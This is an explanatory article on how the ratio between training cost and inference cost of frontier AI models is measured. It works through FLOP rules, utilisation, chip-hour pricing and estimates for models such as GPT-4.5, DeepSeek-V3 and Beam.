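# Training cost and inference cost of frontier AI models: how the ratio is measured

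## What is being compared: training a model and running it

Training and inference are the two main uses of computing for an AI model. Training is the computation that produces the model. The developer does it once, over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question or a coding agent takes a step. Both are expensive for frontier models, the most capable of their day, and people often quote a ratio between the two costs. The same company's ratio can be below one or in the trillions, depending on which training and inference costs they compare.

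People want the ratio for different reasons. Investors need to know how much of the spending is fixed and how much grows with sales to judge whether a developer can earn back what a model cost. Others want to know how large an AI workforce could appear once a training run ends. The developer can switch the training chips to running the model, and if each copy needs little hardware, many copies can start work at once. The ratio also matters for theft and open release, because someone who steals or downloads the weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

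### How a model comes about, and what happens when someone uses it

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The numbers start out random, so the model's first outputs are noise. In pre-training, software feeds the model text cut into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that pre-training Beam, a model whose weights the developer Reflection AI released in November 2026, covered 23.8 trillion tokens and occupied 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days.

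A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or finish a task. Post-training is meant to fix that. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating each attempt is inference. Beam's main reinforcement-learning campaign produced over 100 million attempts on about 10,500 chips in four weeks, and for every chip that updated parameters, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips only generated attempts. The campaign used about 7 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), compared with 3.2 million for pre-training. A modern training run therefore contains a good deal of inference, which still counts as a training cost because the developer pays for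 it once, before release.

After release, the parameters stay fixed. The model processes the user's prompt, produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again for the next. It reuses some stored intermediate results, but must do the rest of the computation again for every token of every answer. Training produces one file that serves every user, so its cost is fixed, while the cost of running the model recurs.

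### Counting the arithmetic

Estimates of either cost usually start from a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

The count depends on how many parameters each token passes through. In many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, that is a small part of the total. Most of their parameters are divided into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Nearly all of Beam's layers hold 256 experts and send each token through 8, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for any one token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but all the experts have to be loaded in memory because any of them may be needed next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic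 AI* (2026) gives the example of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which needs the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model and the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one.

Two approximations do most of the work:

- inference takes about 2 × active parameters, in FLOP per token;
- training takes about 6 × active parameters × training tokens, in FLOP.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, attributes the factor of 2 to one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter. These operations make up the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction and is the only computation inference needs.

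Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the compute this takes from a single layer, which multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of parameters. The backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, in order to update them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, in order to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one. Since the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter, the backward pass takes 4, and training takes 6 in total, three times as many as inference. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) already used the rule in this form.

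The factor of three is fairly accurate outside the textbook case. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI counted operations in several small networks and found that the backward pass took between one and three times as many as the forward pass. The ratio was lowest in networks with most of their arithmetic in the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass an error to. Deep networks that process many examples at once, as language models do, had a ratio close to two, which gives the factor of three when the forward pass is included.

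For Beam, the rules give about 47 billion FLOP per token of inference and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Dividing the training rule by the inference rule cancels the parameter count, so total inference compute equals pre-training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on.

Both rules leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with earlier tokens in the text. The arithmetic this takes per token grows with the length of the text, regardless of the number of parameters. The omission is harmless in pre-training, where Reflection puts attention at about 2% of Beam's arithmetic, but it matters in long texts. For a conventional design with a layer width of about 8,000, How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else at around 64,000 tokens, where the simple rule would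 be wrong by a factor of two. Some designs reach that point only at greater lengths (five in six of Beam's attention layers look back only 512 tokens). The training rule has a second gap, which is probably more serious now. When applied to the pre-training tokens, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounted for more than two thirds of Beam's chip-hours in the two stages.

### From arithmetic to money

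To turn FLOP into dollars one needs the chip's peak speed, the share of that peak it really delivers, and the price of an hour on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write the conversion as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. It is always well under 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Beam's pre-training ran at 21% in normal operation, and at 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

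Utilisation is harder to determine for inference. Generating text one token at a time requires fetching parameters from memory at every step, and the arithmetic units sit idle unless the operator runs many users' requests together. Denain and Wu therefore assume that inference uses chips less efficiently than training. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) found higher utilisation in their inference runs than in their training runs in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a collection of recorded runs on a supercomputer and on Google's chips, though they add that the training software needed more tuning. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, but because utilisation can differ, the ratio of their costs per token can be higher or lower than three to one.

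A chip-hour is usually priced at a rental rate, which varies by chip and by how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an hour on Nvidia's H100 cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median of advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The newer and faster B300 was $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A developer that owns its chips pays for the hardware, the building and the power instead of rent, so an estimate at market rates may differ substantially from its actual expense.

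### Four ratios with one name

Suppose a fictional company, Harrow, trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The training rule gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Harrow's chips peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and run at one third of that, so pre-training takes 10 million chip-hours. Post-training takes another 10 million. The final run is the computation that produced the released model, including post-training. At $3 per chip-hour, it costs $60 million and uses 10,000 chips for twelve weeks.

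When serving the model, the chips reach half the utilisation they had in training, and a million tokens cost Harrow $1. The model handles a trillion tokens a day for 600 days before Harrow retires it. Serving it costs $365 million in the first full year, and serving older models costs another $35 million. Over the same year, Harrow spends $600 million on development compute: experiments, synthetic data, models it never releases, and the final training run.

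| What "the ratio" compares | Harrow's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final run against the cost of one token | $60 million against $0.000001 | 60 trillion to 1 |
| Final run against the model's lifetime inference | $60 million against $600 million | 0.1 to 1 |
| A year's development compute against a year's inference | $600 million against $400 million | 1.5 to 1 |
| Training hardware against the hardware one copy needs | 10,000 chips against 0.06 of a chip | about 170,000 to 1 |

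All four figures describe one company and one model, but the largest and smallest differ by almost fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Although a single token costs very little, Harrow spends ten times as much on serving the model as on the final training run.

The ratio also depends on what counts as training. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over later twelve-month periods. A ratio based on all development compute is therefore four to ten times as high as one based on final runs alone. The ratio of training cost to lifetime inference cost also falls for as long as the model is in service, because inference costs keep accumulating. A yearly comparison includes training spending on models that have no customers yet, because companies spend the development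 compute for a model months before its release.

The hardware ratio needs the most careful definition because it depends on how many copies are running. A copy here means one stream of work at a stated speed, which for Harrow is 50 tokens per second. One chip produces about 830 tokens per second, enough for nearly 17 copies, so each copy uses about 0.06 of a chip. But a copy can't run on 0.06 of a chip by itself. If Harrow's full set of parameters fills the memory of 16 chips, a lone copy occupies all 16 and the ratio drops to 625. The larger ratio applies to the developer, which has work for thousands of copies, and the smaller one applies to a thief who wants to run a single copy.

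### How good the figures are

Developers rarely publish their chip-hours, and even more rarely publish how they divide them between training and inference. The available figures vary widely in how well they are supported, so it helps to sort them into four grades: audited, company-stated, press-reported and modelled.

Audited figures come from accounts that an outside accountant has examined. They usually appear in a securities filing, which a company must publish before it sells shares to the public and which exposes it to lawsuits if it misstates something material. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, reports compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An auditor's opinion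 covers the full-year accounts in such a filing but usually not figures for part of a year, so a half-year number ranks slightly below the top grade.

Company-stated figures are those a developer publishes about itself without an outside check. All of Beam's numbers are of this kind. Readers can often test such figures against each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that training took 180,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens and that the model has 37 billion active parameters. Training on a trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the training rule, which implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. That is an ordinary level of utilisation, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

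Press-reported figures come from leaked documents or anonymous sources. They may be exact, but readers seldom learn what a figure includes, which is most of what they need to know to interpret compute spending.

Modelled figures are outsiders' calculations, based on what is known and on assumptions about the rest. Epoch AI gives the estimates in its database a 90% range, which is within a factor of 3 either way for estimates it labels "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It labels its estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "speculative" because the hardware and the length of the training run are known only secondhand.

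Many published ratios combine figures of different reliability, and such a ratio is only as reliable as its weaker figure. The 22.6% for MiniMax divides a modelled cost of final training runs by the development cost in the company's share-sale documents, so the ratio is also a modelled figure, however reliable the development cost is.

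## Working out what a training run cost

Hardly any developers publish the cost of a frontier training run, so outsiders estimate it from whatever they can find out. If they know the model's size and training data, they count the arithmetic operations. If they know the data centre and the dates, they count chips and days. If they know neither, they rely on the company's remarks or the model's test scores. These methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of three or more for the same model, as they do for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025.

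### Starting from the arithmetic

An estimator who knows the FLOP divides it by what one chip really delivers in an hour, then multiplies the chip-hours by a price. Denain and Wu did this for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They took the 16-bit peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At the cheap end of both ranges, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs

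10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) × $1.50 ≈ $12 million.

At the high end, the training run costs $56 million, nearly five times the cost at the low end, even though the FLOP count in this example is exact.

The method works best for open-weight models, because their developers usually publish the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate the cost, but some assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, chips run faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 1.5 times as high when a developer says it trained in 8-bit. If a developer trained in 8-bit but didn't say so, the estimate is about 50% too high.

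Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. It consists largely of inference, so its utilisation is lower than that of pre-training, but it is hard to know how much lower. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the same prices as before, 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost $21 million to $170 million using the first range, and $42 million to $840 million using the second. Pricing a whole run at pre-training utilisation therefore underestimates its cost, and the error grows with the share of reinforcement learning.

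Many estimates leave out reinforcement learning, but doing so for Beam would omit most of the cost. The B300, which is closely related to Beam's chips, cost $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, pre-training comes to about $35 million, and pre-training plus the main reinforcement-learning campaign comes to about $110 million.

### Starting from the cluster

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. This method doesn't require a utilisation figure, because the developer pays for a chip whether or not it is doing useful arithmetic. It also doesn't require the parameter count, which the leading American developers keep secret.

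Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4.5 when it broke down OpenAI's 2024 spending, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the dates than about the FLOP count. It placed the run at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and estimated the number of chips from satellite images and a third party's figure. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI gives each input a low and a high value, which it treats as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle column below is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is the natural midpoint for quantities that will be multiplied.

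| GPT-4.5 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $0.13 billion | $0.39 billion | $1.19 billion |

The outer columns overstate the uncertainty in the estimate. The low total, for example, is right only if the cluster, the duration and the price are all at the bottom of their ranges. If the three errors are independent and roughly lognormal (symmetric on a scale of ratios), there is an 80% chance that the cost was between about $0.2 billion and $0.75 billion. That range is still wide, even though this is one of the better-documented secret runs.

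The method's weakness is that a satellite image shows how many chips a building could hold, but not how the chips were used. Some may have been installed halfway through the run or used for other projects, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low, since a developer can spread a run over several sites or do the post-training elsewhere.

### Renting and owning

Both methods need a price per chip-hour, and most estimators use a rental rate. This roughly matches how OpenAI paid for GPT-4.5, because it rented nearly all of its computing hardware from cloud companies in 2024. A developer that owns its chips has different costs.

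Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, worked out the owner's cost for models released up to the end of 2023. They started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network and assumed that the hardware loses value at a steady rate, keeping 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. They then charged each training run for the value lost while it was using the hardware, and added electricity. By this method, training GPT-4 cost $40 million, while buying the hardware that trained it would have cost $800 million. Across their sample, costs based on rental prices were about twice the owner's cost.

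The $800 million figure is useful for judging who could afford to enter the business. Comparing training with inference requires spreading the hardware's cost over its life, as in the $40 million figure, because the same chips can go on to serve customers. Most importantly, both sides of the ratio should use the same cost basis. If training and inference are both priced at rental rates, the factor of two between renting and owning cancels. If an estimator prices training at rental rates but takes inference costs from the accounts of a company that owns its hardware, the ratio comes out about twice as high as it should.

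Recent rental prices cast doubt on the assumption of steady depreciation. Epoch AI used a rate of about $2 per H100-hour for GPT-4.5's training, and in October 2026 the average transaction price was $2.74. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a chip that had lost half its value in two years would be unlikely to rent for more than before. An owner who trained a model on H100s in 2024 probably used up less of the chips' value than the formula implies.

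### Company statements

A developer knows its own costs, so its statements can be more informative than an outside estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Most such statements leave open whether the developer also paid to train a larger model that was used in the process, but his second claim rules this out.

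These remarks are vague about amounts and usually about scope as well. Anthropic described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a few tens of millions of dollars. When Epoch AI converted this into training compute for its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the result ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Many people who quote DeepSeek's cost for DeepSeek-V3 don't mention that it leaves out the research that came before the run.

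Developers sometimes disclose a model's training compute only relative to another model's. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP that Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The discrepancy may well come from the GPT-4 estimate, which is uncertain.

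Forecasts of training cost are less reliable than accounts of finished runs. Cottier and colleagues cite Amodei as expecting developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024. That year, his own company released a leading model that had cost a few tens of millions to train.

### Reading compute off test scores

When nothing else is available, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off each curve the compute that matches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks.

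To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. On average the estimate was off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The worst case in its table is DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. The method overestimates the compute of efficient models, and DeepSeek-V2 was efficient for its time. As training methods improve, each new model gets more from the same compute, so curves fitted to older models will tend to overestimate its compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so get part of their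 score from extra inference.

The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, but the size of the cluster suggests a higher figure. At peak speed, H100s would perform 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 185 million chip-hours. At the 30% to 50% utilisation typical of large runs, they would perform 2.0 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, three to five times the benchmark estimate. The two estimates would match only if the chips ran at about 10% of their peak, or 21% with the smallest cluster and shortest run in Epoch AI's ranges.

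Here the compute estimate based on test scores is too low, whereas the usual error is to overestimate. The cluster estimate is probably more accurate because it uses evidence about the run itself. If a model performs worse than its training compute would suggest, the benchmark method underestimates its training cost.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so an estimator can no longer assume that each OpenAI flagship uses more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to put far more compute into post-training, and tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling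 pre-training compute.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough guess from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Post-training needs a large stock of suitable tasks and many trial runs, each of which costs more on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could in the time available and released it.

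Some later data fit this account. In December 2026 Anthropic compared models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, and on its own index of capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Test conditions differed between models, so small gaps mean little, but a model can evidently improve substantially without more pretraining.

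Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was cheaper. OpenAI's spending on development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Counting only final runs in the training-to-inference ratio would therefore make training look cheaper in a year when the company was spending much more on it.

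Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. Tripling post-training adds little to the total cost when it makes up 1% of the run, but doubles the total once post-training is as large as pre-training. A year later, reinforcement learning at Beam took more than twice as many chip-hours as pre-training.

### Anthropic's correction

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, gave outsiders an unusual chance to check their estimates. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,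 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

With Denain and Wu's inputs for pre-training, 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, and more if much of it is reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run at Kaplan's limit would cost roughly 1% to 6% of that. It would also cost well under the billion dollars that Cottier and colleagues projected for the most expensive run by the start of 2027, although their projection was for the largest publicly announced model and Kaplan was writing about most of Anthropic's models.

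Correcting an estimate of training compute changes the ratio of training cost to inference cost by an amount that depends on where the inference figure came from. Suppose an outsider estimated that a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the true figure is 1 × 10^26. If the inference cost comes from the company's accounts, it stays the same, and the ratio falls to a third. If the outsider worked out the inference cost from the model's supposed size, that cost must fall too. Developers tend to increase parameters and training tokens together, so training compute grows with about the square of the parameter count. A third of the compute then means a model that is smaller, and cheaper to run per token, by a factor of about 1.7. The ratio of training cost to cost per token therefore also falls by a factor of about 1.7, rather than 3.

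Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the undisclosed sizes of models, explained in a reply to backslashN how he estimated the training compute of the Claude Opus 4 series. He first assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which makes 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's post he changed this to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, or about 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This cuts the compute to about a quarter but the hardware only to half, from 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000, because he now thinks Anthropic trained in 16-bit, which he takes to be half as fast as 8-bit. His estimate of the cost of serving a token hardly changes. The model is smaller, but he also had to assume that the chips serve it less efficiently, or Anthropic's profit margins would come out too high. The ratio of training cost to the cost of serving a token therefore falls by about half.

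These are one outsider's guesses, and other estimates may have been closer from the start. But for a Claude model whose training compute was estimated at around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a training-to-inference ratio based on that estimate is probably two to four times too high, and so is the break-even use.

Kaplan said "most", so there may be exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may have used more than 10^26. One run at 5 × 10^26 would cost as much as ten at 5 × 10^25, so a few exceptions could account for most of what Anthropic spent on final runs. Kaplan's statement also doesn't apply to other companies. In 2025, Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which it counts among its more precise estimates.

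Developers use large models to write training material for smaller ones, and nobody has settled whether the smaller model's training compute should include a share of the compute used to train the larger one.

### The final run as a share of development

All four methods estimate the final run, which is only a small part of development compute. Denain and Wu could estimate that share for MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and they had published enough about most of their models for outsiders to estimate the training compute.

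Denain and Wu first had to match spending with the right models. To allow for the delay before release, they counted spending from a period that began one quarter before the release period. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which has the same lag.

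They then estimated the cost of each final run by the arithmetic method in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges. In each round they drew one utilisation and one price and applied them to all of a company's models, reasoning that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. An error in the price therefore shifts the estimates for all the company's models in the same direction and doesn't average out.

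| Company | Development compute | Share going to final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Although the companies differ greatly in size, each spent most of the money on something other than the final training runs. That finding is fairly secure, but the individual percentages are much less certain, and each has its own weakness.

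The share of OpenAI's $5 billion in spending that went to final training runs depends mainly on the cost of GPT-4.5. The middle estimate for that model, $0.39 billion, is about four fifths of all OpenAI's final-run spending, so uncertainty about one cluster in Arizona strongly affects the share. The share would be about 6% if GPT-4.5 cost $0.2 billion and about 17% if it cost $0.75 billion. The $5 billion is also uncertain, because it comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over.

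The share of MiniMax's development cost that went to final training runs depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could exclude the cost of Hailuo's final runs but not of the research that led to them. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only payments to outside computing services. Z.ai also has some equipment of its own, so its true development cost is higher and the share spent on final runs is lower.

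The percentages are the final run's share of spending. Its share of the arithmetic would be higher, because chips do more useful work per hour in a final run that engineers have tuned for weeks than in research, where jobs fail and machines sit idle between experiments.

Denain and Wu also looked for evidence that followers need fewer experiments than leaders, since followers can see what worked elsewhere and should be able to skip some of the search. MiniMax's high share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence from these three companies is too limited to settle the question.

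These shares imply that development compute cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. Two years earlier, Cottier and colleagues had used a factor of 1.2 to 4, based mostly on what was known about GPT-3 and two open models from 2022. Part of the gap arises because they counted the work that went into one model, whereas a company's yearly total also includes research that never led to a release.

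## How much use of a model costs as much as training it

A model that stays in service long enough will cost more to run than it did to train. The break-even use is the amount of use, measured in tokens or months of service, at which the two costs are equal. Reaching it doesn't mean the developer has earned its money back, because that also depends on prices.

### The rule of three

By the two approximations for counting arithmetic, inference matches training when

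2 × active parameters × tokens served = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The active parameters cancel, which leaves

break-even use = 3 × training tokens.

A model with ten times as many active parameters costs ten times as much to train on the same text and ten times as much to run, so the break-even use stays the same. For example, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and its V4-Flash has 13 billion, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek states on the models' information page that it pre-trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens. Both therefore break even at about 96 trillion tokens.

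Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applied the same reasoning to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At the time, developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, so inference would have used as much compute as one training run after 30 trillion tokens, or 300 days.

The rule counts arithmetic, and a cost estimate needs at least two corrections:

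break-even use ≈ 3 × training tokens × (inference utilisation ÷ training utilisation) × (cost of the whole run ÷ cost of pre-training).

Harrow, the fictional company, trained its model on 20 trillion tokens. Its chips reach half the utilisation in serving that they reached in training, which halves the break-even use, but post-training doubles the cost of the run, which brings the break-even use back to the 60 trillion tokens, or 60 days of service, that the uncorrected rule gives. Such corrections rarely cancel exactly in real models. For Beam, the rule gives 71 trillion tokens, but including the main reinforcement-learning campaign raises the break-even use to about 230 trillion, if chip utilisation is the same in inference as in pre-training.

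Long contexts, by contrast, reduce the amount of use needed to match training, because attention adds arithmetic to every token served. A model of conventional design that always worked at around 64,000 tokens, where attention doubles the arithmetic, would break even after half as much use. Some newer designs largely avoid this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model that DeepSeek released in September, states that arithmetic per output token rises by only about a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

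Cached input causes the largest errors. When a user sends a second message, the input is the whole conversation, but the server has usually kept the intermediate results from the first message and only has to process the new text. Providers still count the old text as input tokens but charge less for it. OpenAI's price for GPT-6-sol is $2 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, according to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). Cached tokens take storage and some data transfer but very little arithmetic, so the rule of three should leave them out, though published token counts often include them.

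### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case because DeepSeek has published figures for both training and inference. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

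Other evidence supports the total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a hardware paper from the company, reports that 2,048 H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion training tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the pre-training figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), an outside source, calculates about 2.5 million chip-hours from the model's design.

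*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives DeepSeek's inference figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. They cover all use of V3 and of R1, the reasoning model built on V3, through DeepSeek's website, app and API. The models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. This took an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each. At the same $2 an hour per chip, the day cost $87,072.

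| Method | Calculation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5.576 million ÷ $87,072 a day | 64 days |
| Rule of three, all tokens | 44.4 trillion ÷ 776 billion a day | 57 days |
| Rule of three, without cached input | 44.4 trillion ÷ 434 billion a day | 102 days |

The 64 days don't depend on the price of a chip-hour, because DeepSeek used the same chip and the same price for training and inference. The second method comes close to this figure only by luck. It counts cached tokens as if the model had processed them in full, which makes the break-even too early. The third method corrects that mistake, but its result is much further from the true figure, so the rule must contain another error.

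A DeepSeek server handled about 73,700 input tokens a second, including cached ones, or 14,800 output tokens a second, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95 servers and its output 131. The total is within one server of the reported average, so it is reasonable to divide the bill in the same proportion, with about $37,000 for input and $50,000 for output.

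| Kind of token | Cost per million | Share of a training token's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training token | $0.38 | 100% |
| Fresh input token | $0.14 | 37% |
| Output token | $0.30 | 80% |

Under the rule of three, every inference token costs a third as much as a training token. That is nearly right for fresh input, but an output token cost well over twice as much as the rule predicts. This accounts for the whole difference between 102 days and 64 days.

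Output is expensive because the model writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch the stored results for all the text so far. Zhao and colleagues put these at 70 kilobytes per token of text for DeepSeek-V3. The average output token followed 4,989 tokens of stored text, so the chips had to read about 350 megabytes of stored results to produce it. The chips can read the model's parameters once for many users, but they must read each user's stored results separately, so serving users together doesn't reduce this part of the work. Attention also added about 13% to the arithmetic for a training token over the simple rule, and if that addition grows in proportion to the length of the text, it would be about 30% for an output token.

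An outside team has come close to DeepSeek's serving costs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 96 H100 chips that produced output for $0.20 per million tokens. That is a third less than DeepSeek's own figure, but the test used uniform inputs of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek had to handle whatever its users sent and keep capacity ready.

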